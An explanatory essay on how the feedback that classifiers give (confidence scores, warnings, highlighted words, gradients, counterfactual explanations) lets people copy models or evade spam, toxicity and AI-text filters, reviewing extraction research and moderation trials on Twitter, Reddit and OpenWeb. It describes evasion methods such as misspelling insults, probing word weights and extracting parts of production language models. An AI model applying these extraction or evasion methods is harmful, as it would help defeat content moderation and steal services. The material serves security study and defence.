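Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that this method worked on commercial services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML let customers upload data, train a model and send it queries, and all four returned precise confidence values with each prediction. Google and BigML also let customers charge others for using their models, so someone who copied a model could avoid the fees.

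The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon, they used 650 queries to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents. Copying a model that predicts people's income took 1,485 queries and cost fifteen cents. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

The income model was harder to copy because Amazon sorted numbers such as age into ranges and gave each range its own weight. The researchers found the edges of the ranges by changing one number at a time until the output changed. Amazon also accepted incomplete queries and treated the missing features as zero, which made it easy to isolate the weight of each remaining feature.

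BigML used decision trees, which classify an input by putting it through a series of tests instead of adding up weights. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf with its own label and confidence value. An unusual value can identify the leaf, although the values don't give equations to solve. The researchers changed one feature at a time to see when the input moved to a different leaf, which revealed the tests in the tree. They copied a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves exactly, using 1,150 queries.

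They also attacked several of BigML's public trees on their own computers, using only what the online service would have revealed. One was a spam detector with 219 leaves but only 78 different combinations of label and confidence. Copying it took 21,808 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.7% of test emails. When the attack didn't use incomplete queries, it took about twice as many queries, and agreement fell to 87.2%.

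Most of these models were small, but copying a large one well doesn't always require a query for every unknown number. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy a face recognition model with 412,160 unknown numbers. The copy's probabilities differed from the original's by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

A much less accurate copy can still help with evasion. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and colleagues, who aimed for copies that agreed with the original about 80% of the time. Inputs designed to fool these copies were also likely to fool the originals. Pearce and Landers could therefore have learned useful words from a fairly poor copy of Proofpoint's filter.

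### Rounding the scores or hiding them

Operators can make scores less revealing by rounding them. At the time, Amazon reported scores to 16 significant digits and BigML to five decimal places. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on logistic regression models with three or more classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

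The four-word filter shows why rounding to two decimal places, or whole percentages, gives limited protection. "Meeting" alone displays 2%, so its actual score is between 1.5% and 2.5%. Because the empty message's score is also rounded, the word's weight could be anywhere from −2.24 to −1.62. But a prober can avoid the ends of the scale, where rounding hides the most. "Bonus" displays 73% and "bonus meeting" displays 27%, which puts the weight of "meeting" between −2.04 and −1.94. Even if the filter rounded to the nearest ten percent, the display would drop from 70% to 30%, enough to show that "meeting" lowers the score.

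A mail administrator trying to understand why the filter blocked an invoice probably doesn't need more than whole percentages, but a prober doesn't either.

Rounding worked better for decision trees because it made different leaves look the same. Rounding to three or four decimal places seriously weakened the attack on most of the classification trees. The attack kept working on two trees, including one that predicts how important an email is, until the researchers rounded to two places.

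Completely hiding the scores made copying much slower. The researchers' best general method for copying a model from its labels alone trains a rough copy on random queries, then queries the inputs that the copy is least sure about. They also tried Lowd and Meek's line search, which took about 2,050 queries on the two-class models. The table gives the average number of queries and how often the copy agreed with the original.

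| Type of model | With scores | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% | 827 queries, over 99% |
| Logistic regression, three or more classes | 260 queries, 100% | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% |
| Small neural network | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% | 108,200 queries, about 99% |

Without scores, the attacks needed 20 to 100 times as many queries, and the copies were usually slightly worse. The researchers doubted that copying the neural networks this way would still be cheaper than paying for predictions. A spammer with millions of messages to send might still be willing to make the extra queries.

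### Larger models and other people's services

The neural networks in these experiments had a single hidden layer of 20 nodes, which is tiny by current standards. Later researchers attacked much larger models, including models run by other people. According to PromptRiskDB, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley copied commercial translation systems through their public interfaces, then used the copies to find inputs that made the live Google Translate and Systran websites drop sentences or produce vulgar translations.

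Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* notes that Carlini and colleagues published attacks in March 2024 that extracted part of the language models behind ChatGPT and Google's PaLM-2. The podcast episode *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (Security Cryptography Whatever, 2025) mentions attacks that led OpenAI to turn off some features. OpenAI's remedy, like the one for Proofpoint's header, was to reduce what users could see.

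Researchers now also distinguish between a copy's accuracy and its fidelity. The course slides *Model stealing* (2025) define accuracy as how well the copy does the task and fidelity as how closely it imitates the original. If a copy of the four-word filter let the gym receptionist's email through, it would be more accurate than the original but less faithful. Someone who wants a free spam filter needs accuracy, but a spammer needs fidelity because the original filter's mistakes let spam through.

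Proofpoint has also changed its methods, and now uses a model derived from BERT to pick out harmless messages among those that users report as phishing. Such a model has no fixed word weights to solve for, so a prober would have to train a copy on many examples, as Pearce and Landers did. Harvey Mudd College's *Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a student project that Proofpoint sponsored to test how well different classifiers and defences work against emails that attackers have altered but people can still read.

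## What ordinary users do with comment warnings and removal notices

Unlike Pearce and Landers, who set out to copy a filter, most people who see a classifier's feedback only want to post a comment, and they see that feedback once or twice, not thousands of times. Records from several platforms show that after a warning or removal, some people correct the comment, some disguise the offending word, and many change nothing.

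### One warning per comment

OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites, began testing a warning in May 2020 on sites including AOL, Salon and Newsweek. In *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions*, Simon reports the results for more than 50,000 users and 400,000 comments. OpenWeb studied its own product and published the results on its own website.

The company's moderation software, which used Perspective's toxicity scores, checked each comment when its author submitted it. If the software was about to reject the comment or send it to a human moderator, users in the test group first saw a message urging them to take another look. They could edit the comment, or post it anyway and accept the outcome. Users in the control group saw no message.

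Of the users who saw the warning, 34% edited the comment, 36% posted it unchanged and 12% gave up. The other 18% tested the feature by posting the comment again, either after refreshing the page or as a reply to a different comment.

Among those who edited, 54% produced what Simon calls an "immediately permissible" comment, or about 18% of everyone who saw the warning. The term is generous because it includes comments that the software sent to a human moderator instead of rejecting outright, and some of those probably never appeared.

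Users got one chance to rethink each comment, "in order to deter them from gaming the system". Under this rule, the spammer who needed two edits to get "free bonus" past the four-word filter would have been one edit short, unless they guessed both words at once.

But the rule counts edits to a comment, and a user can start a new comment with the same text. The 18% who reposted did roughly that, though some may have thought the page was broken. OpenWeb also lets publishers suspend people who keep trying to post a rejected comment, which is one of several ways to limit attempts.

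Simon's team read hundreds of edited comments and sorted the edits into types. One user replaced "crap" with "stuff". Another deleted an insult in front of the word "liar" but kept "liar". A third had written a swear word without its vowels and, after the warning, put spaces between the remaining letters. Some people edited the wrong part of the comment, probably because they couldn't tell what had triggered the warning. Simon lists tricking the system as a separate type but gives no percentages for any type, so the share of permissible edits that were real improvements is unknown.

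OpenWeb's main result has the same problem. The share of comments approved was 2% to 4% higher in the test group, but a comment disguised to get past the software can raise that figure as much as a polite one. The test group was also slightly more likely to return to the site, which at least suggests that the warnings didn't drive many people away.

### A misspelling that cut a score from 84% to 20%

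Perspective gives a comment a score for toxicity, which its makers define as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes three ways websites use the score: to warn people before they post, to sort comments for human moderators, and to publish low-scoring comments without review.

When Google launched Perspective in 2017, a demonstration page showed the toxicity score of any phrase a visitor typed in. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) changed the page's sample phrases by hand. In one version they misspelled the insult, and in another they spelled it correctly but added "not", which reversed the meaning.

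| Sample phrase | Original score | Insult misspelled | "Not" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A climate comment ending "you're an idiot" | 84% | 20% ("idiiot") | 73% |
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | 13% ("mo.ron") | 65% |

Misspelling the insult as "idiiot" removed most of the score, although anyone can still read the word. Taking the insult back would have lowered the score by only 11 points. Someone trying to lower the score would therefore have learned to misspell insults rather than withdraw them.

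A comment that passes after an edit isn't necessarily better. The classifier's score is an estimate based on how people rated other comments, so an edit can lower it by making the comment less rude or by making the rudeness harder for the classifier to recognise. The lower score doesn't show the website's operators which of these happened.

Hosseini and colleagues also found that a misspelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others. A user could therefore build a dictionary of misspellings, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer builds a list of good words. The researchers suggested running a spell checker first, but thought it might cause more false alarms. They considered it impractical to train the classifier on every variant of every word. They also proposed temporarily blocking users who fail the classifier's check several times.

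These scores come from a model that Google has since replaced more than once, often without telling anyone. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that when researchers rescored a standard set of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 changed in the other direction. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested an updated model on toxic language that earlier tools had missed and still found "troubling shortcomings".

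Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It is now weeks from closing, stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026, and offers users no direct help with moving to another service.

No single service has replaced Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues compare several alternatives and find fault with all of them. Detoxify, the most popular open-source option, was trained on data that Perspective's makers released, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation classifier at any time. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models that classify text against a written policy, so whoever writes the policy defines toxicity.

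Many sites seem to be moving to general-purpose language models. On the support forum of Discourse, whose plugin relied on Perspective, the advice to forum owners is to use the software's AI features instead. According to *API de perspectiva de Google para Discourse*, the Spanish version of that discussion, customers already use a feature they can adapt to their own community.

A current language model can read "idiiot", so the 2017 misspelling trick would probably fail against it. If each site writes its own policy, a wording that passes on one site may fail on another. Even with both changes, a site owner still can't tell from the verdict alone whether an edited comment became more polite or just harder to classify.

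### Twitter's randomised trial

Twitter ran a larger and better documented test than OpenWeb's. It enrolled 219,052 users over six weeks in early 2021 and randomly assigned half of them to see warnings (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022, *Reconsidering Tweets*). All three researchers worked at Twitter at the time, and the company paid for the study.

The warning appeared when someone was about to post an English reply that scored above a threshold on Twitter's BERT-based classifier. It showed the reply and let the user send, edit or delete it. Nobody saw more than two warnings a day. Before the trial, the researchers asked panels of five people to judge 1,929 tweets that would have triggered the warning. A majority of the panel called the tweet toxic in 95% of cases, so roughly one warning in twenty was a false positive.

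Users sent 69% of the tweets unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The researchers then compared the original and posted versions of 100 revised tweets.

| What the user changed | Share of revised tweets |
|---|---|
| Removed profanity or an attack | 37% |
| Nothing that affected the offensive part | 23% |
| Disguised the profanity, for example with asterisks | 18% |
| Abbreviated the profanity | 9% |
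| Replaced one attack with another | 9% |
| Added an attack | 3% |

Of all the tweets that triggered a warning, about 8% became less offensive and about 6% kept their profanity in disguised or abbreviated form. Including the 9% that users cancelled, the warning led to an improvement nearly three times as often as to a disguise.

The people who used asterisks may not have been trying to fool the classifier. Twitter let them post the original with one click, so they had no need to get past it. Some may have thought "f\*\*\*" was the polite version. The researchers counted it as equally offensive, which is reasonable from the recipient's point of view. OpenWeb's users had a stronger motive for disguise, because posting the comment unchanged could mean that nobody would see it.

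As a second check, the researchers showed 1,113 revised tweets to outside annotators, without the originals. Most annotators judged 34% of these tweets non-toxic. That is close to the 37% in the table, although a few of those tweets may never have been toxic.

Users who saw warnings posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20 in the control group. The total number of replies didn't change significantly. But the researchers counted offensive replies with the same classifier that triggered the warnings, so an offensive reply counted as inoffensive if asterisks brought its score below the threshold.

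By a rough calculation, tweets with disguised or abbreviated profanity would account for less than a third of the 6.4% reduction, even if every such tweet escaped the classifier. The test group wrote about 213,000 tweets that triggered the warning and revised about 47,000 of them. If 27% of those revisions disguised or abbreviated the profanity, there were around 12,600 such tweets, compared with a reduction of about 44,000 replies. This is only an approximate upper limit, because the sample of 100 tweets came from the first week of the trial.

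However, the calculation covers only edits made after a warning. A user who learned from the first warning to write "f\*\*\*" in future might never trigger another, and would appear to have reformed. The researchers found that 12.9% fewer people in the test group than in the control group reached a fifth offensive tweet. They interpret this as a lasting change in behaviour, which it may well be, but a change in spelling could produce the same figure.

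Evidence from people who never saw the warning is more convincing, because they had no reason to change their spelling. In the test group, 2.9% of their replies to tweets that had triggered the warning were offensive, compared with 3.1% of replies to tweets in the control group that would have triggered it. Katsaros and colleagues attribute this small but statistically significant difference to mimicry, meaning that people who see less abuse write less of it.

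Later evidence makes the mimicry explanation less certain. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) found no change in behaviour when the neighbourhood network Nextdoor hid offensive content in two randomised trials with 200,000 users. Another possible explanation for Twitter's result is that users cancelled their worst tweets, which would have drawn the angriest replies.

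The warning's effect also wore off. Users cancelled 11% of tweets the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that, while the share they sent unchanged kept rising. Most of Twitter's users seem to have learned to click past the message. They don't appear to have been working out where the threshold was, because someone probing a classifier edits more as they go along.

### Rules that appear while people type

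Reddit gives its users much more feedback than OpenWeb or Twitter did. Volunteer moderators run each Reddit community, and many use AutoModerator, a program that removes or flags posts matching patterns the moderators have chosen. In 2023 Reddit tested Post Guidance, a feature that checks for similar patterns while the user is still writing. In the AskReddit community, for example, every title must end with a question mark. If a draft title doesn't, the user sees a message explaining the rule and can't submit the post until they add the question mark.

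Post Guidance shows a verdict and a reason after every change to the draft, as many times as the user likes. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested it on 97,616 people who started writing a post in one of 33 communities, switching the feature on for a randomly chosen half. Two of the four researchers worked at Reddit.

| Posts | Without Post Guidance | With Post Guidance |
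|---|---|---|
| Started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Stayed up | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but 5.8% more of their posts stayed up. AutoModerator removed 35% fewer posts, as one would expect if people had fixed their mistakes before posting.

Human moderators, however, didn't remove fewer posts. Among people who had submitted at least one post, moderators removed 17.7% more posts from those with Post Guidance than from those without it. The researchers think some users discovered which word a community had banned and altered it with punctuation, so the post got past AutoModerator to a human who recognised the word.

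That probably happened to some extent, but other explanations fit too. A user might add the missing question mark to a title in good faith and still break a rule that only a human can check. Without Post Guidance, AutoModerator would have removed that post before a moderator got to it. Leaving out the people who didn't submit anything also means the comparison is no longer a fair experiment, because Post Guidance discouraged some of them from posting. The researchers acknowledge that this could bias the result.

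Readers' reactions suggest that most of the changes were honest. Posts by people with the feature received 36% more upvotes and 29% more comments, which a user can't earn just by rewording a post to avoid matching a pattern. Part of this gain may have come at the expense of the control group, whose posts competed for attention in the same communities.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish users who break rules in good faith, because they don't know them, from those who break them in bad faith, because they don't care. They recommend using Post Guidance for the first group and leaving rules against spam in AutoModerator, which acts only after a user submits a post.

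The kind of rule seems to matter as much as the kind of user. Feedback is safest when passing the check is the same as obeying the rule. AskReddit requires titles to end with a question mark, and any title that does so complies, whatever its author intended, so the community loses nothing by announcing the rule. But if a community bans a particular insult, a user can misspell it and pass the check while still defeating the rule's purpose.

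Patterns can't enforce a rule such as "be kind", but the researchers suggest that language models could. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which a classifier built on the language model GPT-4.1 judges each comment before it appears on a mock social network. If the comment doesn't show intellectual humility, the program holds it back and suggests how to improve it. The participant can then post the original, the suggestion or something in between.

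When the system suggests a rewrite, users have much less reason to disguise a comment, because they can get an acceptable version with one click. Passing the classifier is then even weaker evidence about the writer, who may have accepted the suggested text without becoming any humbler.

### Explaining a removal afterwards

Many users get no warning and learn about a rule only when their post is removed. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand the reason for it, so they couldn't correct their mistake.

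Moderation experts disagree with platforms about whether to be open with users. Most experts interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) thought that secrecy erodes users' trust, and several mentioned the platforms' fear that openness helps "bad actors" manipulate their systems.

Reddit is a good place to study this because only some removals there come with an explanation. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million posts, sorted the explanations by topic, and used regression models to relate them to what users did next. According to the abstract, quoted in the forum discussion *Transparency in moderation really matters*, users who received explanations had lower odds of a later removal. Explanations from human moderators did not reduce those odds more than explanations from bots, so a community may not need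 volunteers to write each one.

This study was observational, so the researchers didn't randomly assign who received an explanation. A moderator might explain the rules to a newcomer who forgot a required tag, but remove a spammer's advertisement without comment. The newcomer would probably have fewer posts removed in future than the spammer, even if the explanation made no difference. A regression can adjust for differences recorded in the data, such as how often someone has posted before, but not for a moderator's impression that someone means well.

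It is also unclear what a later post staying up shows, since its author may have learned the rule or only what AutoModerator looks for. *Balancing Acts*, a study of about 10,000 Reddit users and 99,000 posts, partly addresses this by also measuring upvotes. According to the UF Warrington College of Business, where one of its authors works, users whose posts had been removed went on to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes, and both changes were larger when they had received an explanation. That favours learning over evasion, although this study too reports only associations.

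In *Who, Why, and How*, the largest study so far, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. They note that it is unclear whether the benefits in earlier work came from "genuine norm compliance or strategic circumvention", and their study doesn't settle the question either.

Their own measure can't separate the two. They estimate the probability that a user has sharply cut back on posting, which they call self-censorship, and the probability that moderators keep removing an unusually large share of the user's posts, which they call resistance. Compliance is what remains:

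P(compliance) = (1 − P(self-censorship)) × (1 − P(resistance))

If a user has a 10% probability of self-censorship and a 20% probability of resistance, the probability of compliance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A user who keeps posting the same insults with altered spelling and never gets caught has a compliance score close to 100%.

By this measure, users complied more and withdrew less after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator or an account representing the whole moderation team. This may be because bots handle more of the straightforward cases, but people might also find it easier to accept a correction from a program than from a person. The 2019 study also found no advantage for human explanations.

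A detailed explanation was associated with less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. The details help a user fix a badly formatted title, but a user who posted harassment probably already knew what was wrong, so the details are more useful to them for arguing with the moderator or wording the next attempt.

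## Explanations that show which words mattered

Some explanations give each part of the input a number showing how much it affected a classifier's score. Many start from the input gradient, which lists how fast the score would rise or fall if each feature increased slightly. For an image, software can display the gradient as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that affect the score most.

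In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) showed how quickly an attacker can reconstruct a model from these gradients. They considered a hypothetical service that returns a gradient with each score, and tested their attack on models they had trained themselves.

### One gradient reveals every weight

The four-word filter sums weights, so adding "bonus" raises the total by 3 whatever else the message contains. The gradient of the total is therefore 3 for "bonus", 2 for "free", −2 for "meeting" and −1.5 for "minutes" in every message. A single query that returns the gradient reveals all four weights, including those of words that aren't in the message.

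If the filter displays a probability *p* instead of a total, the gradient for each word is its weight multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). "Free bonus" has a probability of 0.953, so *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.045 and the gradient for "bonus" is about 0.136. A prober can divide the gradient by *p*(1 − *p*) to get the weight of 3, then use the displayed probability to find the filter's constant. This takes one query, compared with five when the filter shows only scores.

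Highlighting usually covers only the words in the message. Exact word weights for "free bonus" would show 3 for "free" and 2 for "bonus", but not the weight of "meeting". A prober could find helpful words in this kind of filter by pasting hundreds of candidates into one message and reading off their weights.

### Finding a network's units one at a time

A neural network has more than one list of weights. In the small networks that Milli and colleagues analyse, a layer of units sits between the input and the score, and each unit has its own list. A unit contributes to the score when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and switches off when that sum is negative.

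Suppose a filter with two units looks at how often "bonus" (*b*) and "meeting" (*m*) appear per hundred words:

score = max(3*b* − 3*m*, 0) + max(2*b* − *m*, 0)

The prober keeps *b* at 1 and gradually raises *m*.

| Value of *m* | Units switched on | Gradient for "bonus" | Gradient for "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Both | 5 | −4 |
| Between 1 and 2 | Second only | 2 | −1 |
| Above 2 | Neither | 0 | 0 |

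The gradient stays constant until a unit switches off. At *m* = 1 it changes by 3 for "bonus" and by 3 in the opposite direction for "meeting", which are the first unit's weights. At *m* = 2 it changes by 2 and 1, which are the second unit's weights.

To find the points where the gradient jumps, the prober takes two inputs with different gradients and repeatedly halves the distance between them. Milli and colleagues search along a randomly chosen line, because two units are unlikely to switch on or off at almost the same point on it. Each jump reveals one unit's weights but not their signs, because the prober can't tell whether that unit switched off or one with opposite signs switched on. Two more queries per unit determine the signs.

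The number of queries needed grows roughly in line with the number of units and doesn't depend on how many features the network reads. By the researchers' formula, a network with 20 units should take several hundred queries. If that network reads 3,000 words, it has about 60,000 weights, and learning them from scores alone takes on the order of 60,000 queries.

Gradients save a prober many queries, in large part because a single gradient for 3,000 words contains 3,000 numbers. A prober who sees only scores can estimate the same gradient by changing each feature slightly, using one query per feature. Hiding gradients while still showing precise scores therefore makes the attack much slower but doesn't prevent it.

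The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, exact gradients and features that can vary continuously. A feature that records only whether a word is present or absent doesn't meet the last condition.

### Ten queries instead of a thousand

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method. They trained a copy to match both the original's scores and its gradients, and compared it with a copy trained on scores alone. The original networks classified handwritten digits or small photographs. The table shows roughly how many queries each approach needed to produce an accurate copy.

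| Original model | With gradients | With scores only |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, one layer | 1 | 784 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 10 | 1,000 |
| Photographs, convolutional network | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger photograph classifiers, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. They also helped less when the researchers guessed the wrong type of network, and in one case they hardly helped.

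Gradients were especially useful to a prober who had no suitable images. By submitting random noise, a prober could build a digit classifier that was 84% accurate from ten queries that returned gradients. Ten thousand queries that returned only scores produced one that was 71% accurate. These figures measure how often the copies classified digits correctly, not how closely they matched the original classifier.

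*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes a later method that also needed no real images. It reached 81% accuracy on photographs after 2.5 million queries with gradients, compared with 20 million without them. Most services would notice even 2.5 million queries.

### An explanation that suggests a change

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would alter the result. For "free bonus", the four-word filter could suggest removing "bonus", which lowers the total from 5 to 2 and is the only one-word change that gets the message through.

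The sender now has an accepted text exactly on the threshold, which is a good starting point for testing suspicious words one at a time. Lowd and Meek's prober had to use queries to find such a text.

The sender has to drop the offer to follow this suggestion. If the filter instead suggested adding "meeting" and "minutes", both the spammer and the gym receptionist could keep the offer.

When features can vary continuously, one counterfactual can reveal an entire linear classifier. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* for services that return the nearest input on the boundary by straight-line distance. The shortest route to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight. For "free bonus", that would mean removing 0.47 of "bonus" and 0.31 of "free", then adding 0.31 of "meeting" and 0.23 of "minutes".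 These amounts are in the same ratio as the sizes of the weights, 3 : 2 : 2 : 1.5.

A prober can't add 0.31 of a word, so this result doesn't carry over directly to a text filter. Otto and colleagues also consider services that measure distance by adding up the sizes of the changes. The nearest counterfactual may then change only one feature, which reveals less. In that case, a prober needs at most one more counterfactual than there are features, so at most five for a filter with four features.

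### Copying a model from 250 counterfactuals

Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used explanations to train copies of three small neural networks that had been trained on personal records. Each query returned a verdict on the submitted record and a similar record with the opposite verdict. The researchers trained their copies on both records, so every query gave them an example from each side of the decision boundary.

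The table shows how often the copies agreed with the originals. The ordinary copies used verdicts without counterfactuals.

| What the model predicts | 250 queries with counterfactuals | Ordinary copy (number of queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 92% | 81% (8,059) |
| Reoffending within two years | 90–91% | 71–85% (1,192) |
| Credit card default | 98% | 89% (4,948) |

The ordinary copies were poor, which makes counterfactuals look better than they might otherwise. The copy of the income model predicted people's real incomes correctly 76.06% of the time, and the copy of the credit model was right 77.86% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would work about as well, so these copies may have learned little except which answer was more common. A better ordinary attack would probably narrow the gap.

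Copies matched the original model more closely when the service returned several different counterfactuals per query. This creates a trade-off for operators, because several suggestions also help honest users, who may be able to follow one but not another. When Aïvodji and colleagues assumed that the prober knew nothing about the training data and made up records at random, 1,000 queries produced copies of the income model that agreed with it 84% to 86% of the time.

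### What is known about text

Oksuz and colleagues found that most research on these attacks uses tabular data or images, and very little uses text. The closest evidence on text comes from work on making language models smaller. In *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) trained small text classifiers to imitate larger ones. They asked GPT-4o to change each text slightly to flip its label, for example by turning "I loved the movie" into "I hated the movie". They kept the changes that flipped the larger model's label.

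Trained on eight film reviews, the small classifier was 71% accurate. When the researchers replaced four of the reviews with counterfactual versions of the other four, accuracy rose to 84%. With 64 reviews, counterfactuals gave almost no advantage, and with 512, the classifier trained without them was slightly better. The small classifiers also learned from the larger model's scores, and counterfactuals helped much less without those scores.

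GPT-4o wrote these counterfactuals and the large classifier only labeled them, so a prober can generate suggestions elsewhere even if the operator refuses to offer any. A counterfactual that reverses the meaning is useful for copying a classifier, but it doesn't help someone who wants to get the original message through.

Someone trying to evade a classifier benefits from knowing which words to disguise. According to *destroR* (2025), a paper on defending Bengali text classifiers, many attacks rank the words in a text by their influence and then replace the most influential ones. Without an explanation, a prober can get this ranking by deleting each word in turn and checking how the score changes. This takes about 215 queries for a review of 215 words, while word-level highlighting gives the ranking in one query.

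The same ranking may be of little use for copying a model. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUTPURSE*, took an existing attack on tabular-data classifiers that uses explanations to choose which features to change next. They replaced the ranking with a random choice and found no systematic difference across six datasets.

LIME, a popular explanation method, also sorts numbers such as age into ranges, and using the edges of those ranges did improve the copies' agreement with the originals, by up to 41 percentage points. But by default LIME derives the edges from a sample of data, not from the classifier, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without the explanations. Magara and colleagues built an attack that used no explanations, and on data with continuous features, its copies agreed with the originals 7 points more often than the earlier attack's.

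In these experiments, the attacker could already see probabilities and knew what type of model to train. The result suggests that a ranking gives an attacker little extra help when a service already shows precise scores. How much it would help when the service shows only verdicts remains unclear.

### Highlights and rewrites in writing assistants

Writing assistants combine several kinds of feedback. Grammarly's *AI Detector* splits a text into sections, checks each for patterns typical of AI writing, reports what percentage of the text appears to be AI-generated, and marks those passages. If the detector judges ten passages separately, the marks can provide up to 10 bits of information, and a prober could test ten wordings at once.

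Grammarly's *AI Rewriter user guide* describes a separate tool that highlights phrases as "almost always AI", "usually AI" or "sometimes AI" and offers several replacements for each. The guide presents these labels as a measure of how often AI uses a phrase. This differs from a word weight, because a phrase can be common in AI writing without having much effect on the detector's verdict.

A detection service's suggested rewrites may not get past its own detector. Grammarly warns that its detector will probably flag text rewritten by its other tools, because a language model writes the replacements. A rewrite is a counterfactual only if it changes the classifier's verdict. Unless the service has checked that it does, the user still has to test it.

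An automatic rewrite can help people disguise a text without teaching them anything about the classifier. Carleton College's *Grammarly Revisited* describes a "humanizer" intended to make AI-generated text sound more natural. University at Buffalo's *Grammarly's new AI tools* describes a demonstration showing that students can accept rewritten paragraphs without reading them. Automatic rewriting is also convenient for honest writers, but it may change their meaning.

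Google's advertising system gives more direct reasons. According to Google's *PolicyViolationKey*, an error can include the name of the policy and the exact text that violated it. *Policy Exemption Requests* explains how advertisers can use these details to request an exemption. A writer whose text the classifier has misjudged can therefore challenge the decision without rewording anything.

The table compares the options for "free bonus", supposing that it appears in a longer email.

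| Feedback | How it helps an honest writer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "Promotional content" | Shows which rule to check | The category, but not the wording |
| The sentence marked | Shows where to look | Which part of the email to test |
| "Bonus" +3, "free" +2 | Shows which word to change first | The weights of both words |
| A rewrite that the filter has checked | Provides a finished text, if the meaning is right | An accepted text |
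| An unchecked rewrite | Provides a draft that may still fail | Nothing until someone submits it |

Naming the policy and marking the sentence that triggered it seems to be the best compromise for most writers. A receptionist advertising a class, for example, can see that the filter misclassified her notice as spam, and she has something specific to contest. She would learn little more from the exact weight of each word, but those weights would save a prober many queries.

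### When an inaccurate explanation protects the classifier

Many explanations only approximate what a classifier does, which might seem to protect it from probing. LIME usually explains a verdict by deleting different words from the text and recording how the score changes. It then fits a simple set of word weights to the results, as *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes. The weights apply only to texts similar to the original and can change between runs.

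Approximating an explanation doesn't protect a model if the result still contains what the attacker needs. Milli and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several slightly altered versions of an image to produce a cleaner saliency map. Copies of the model made from these averaged gradients were practically as good as those made from exact gradients. In another study that Oksuz and colleagues review, deliberately distorting the explanations changed the accuracy of the copies by at most 0.65 percentage points.

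Other changes do remove useful information. Oksuz and colleagues describe a service that generated its counterfactuals using differential privacy, a way of adding carefully measured randomness. Copies made with these counterfactuals were little better than copies made without any, although the counterfactuals remained somewhat useful to users. The attacker can still use whatever scores or verdicts the service shows.

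A poor explanation can be worse for honest users than no explanation. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) tested LIME, SHAP and Anchor on three AI-text detectors. They mixed sentences from human and AI texts, then checked whether the word ranked as most important came from the kind of text the detector had predicted. It did 55% of the time for LIME, compared with 57% for a random ranking and 69% for SHAP.

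The researchers also asked 36 students to predict the detectors' verdicts before and after seeing explanations. Accuracy fell from 74% to 64% among students who saw LIME's explanations, yet they rated the explanations more useful than the other groups rated theirs. SHAP's and Anchor's explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing explanations like these to untrained users.

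The highlights might not have helped an evader much either. When the researchers hid the ten words that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, about half of the detectors' correct verdicts became wrong, but hiding ten random words had the same effect.

Evaders, however, can test an explanation by making the suggested change and resubmitting the text. Suppose the four-word filter wrongly highlights "free" as the main problem with "free bonus". The receptionist deletes "free", sees that the filter still blocks "bonus", and may give up. A spammer who gets the same result has lost one query and tries removing "bonus" next.

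## AI-text detectors that hide their score from students

Turnitin's software checks coursework for plagiarism and AI writing. Students who submit essays through it can sometimes revise and resubmit them, but they don't see the AI detector's score. They can still test their essays on public detectors, so hiding the score protects Turnitin's detector only if passing a public detector is a poor guide to passing Turnitin's.

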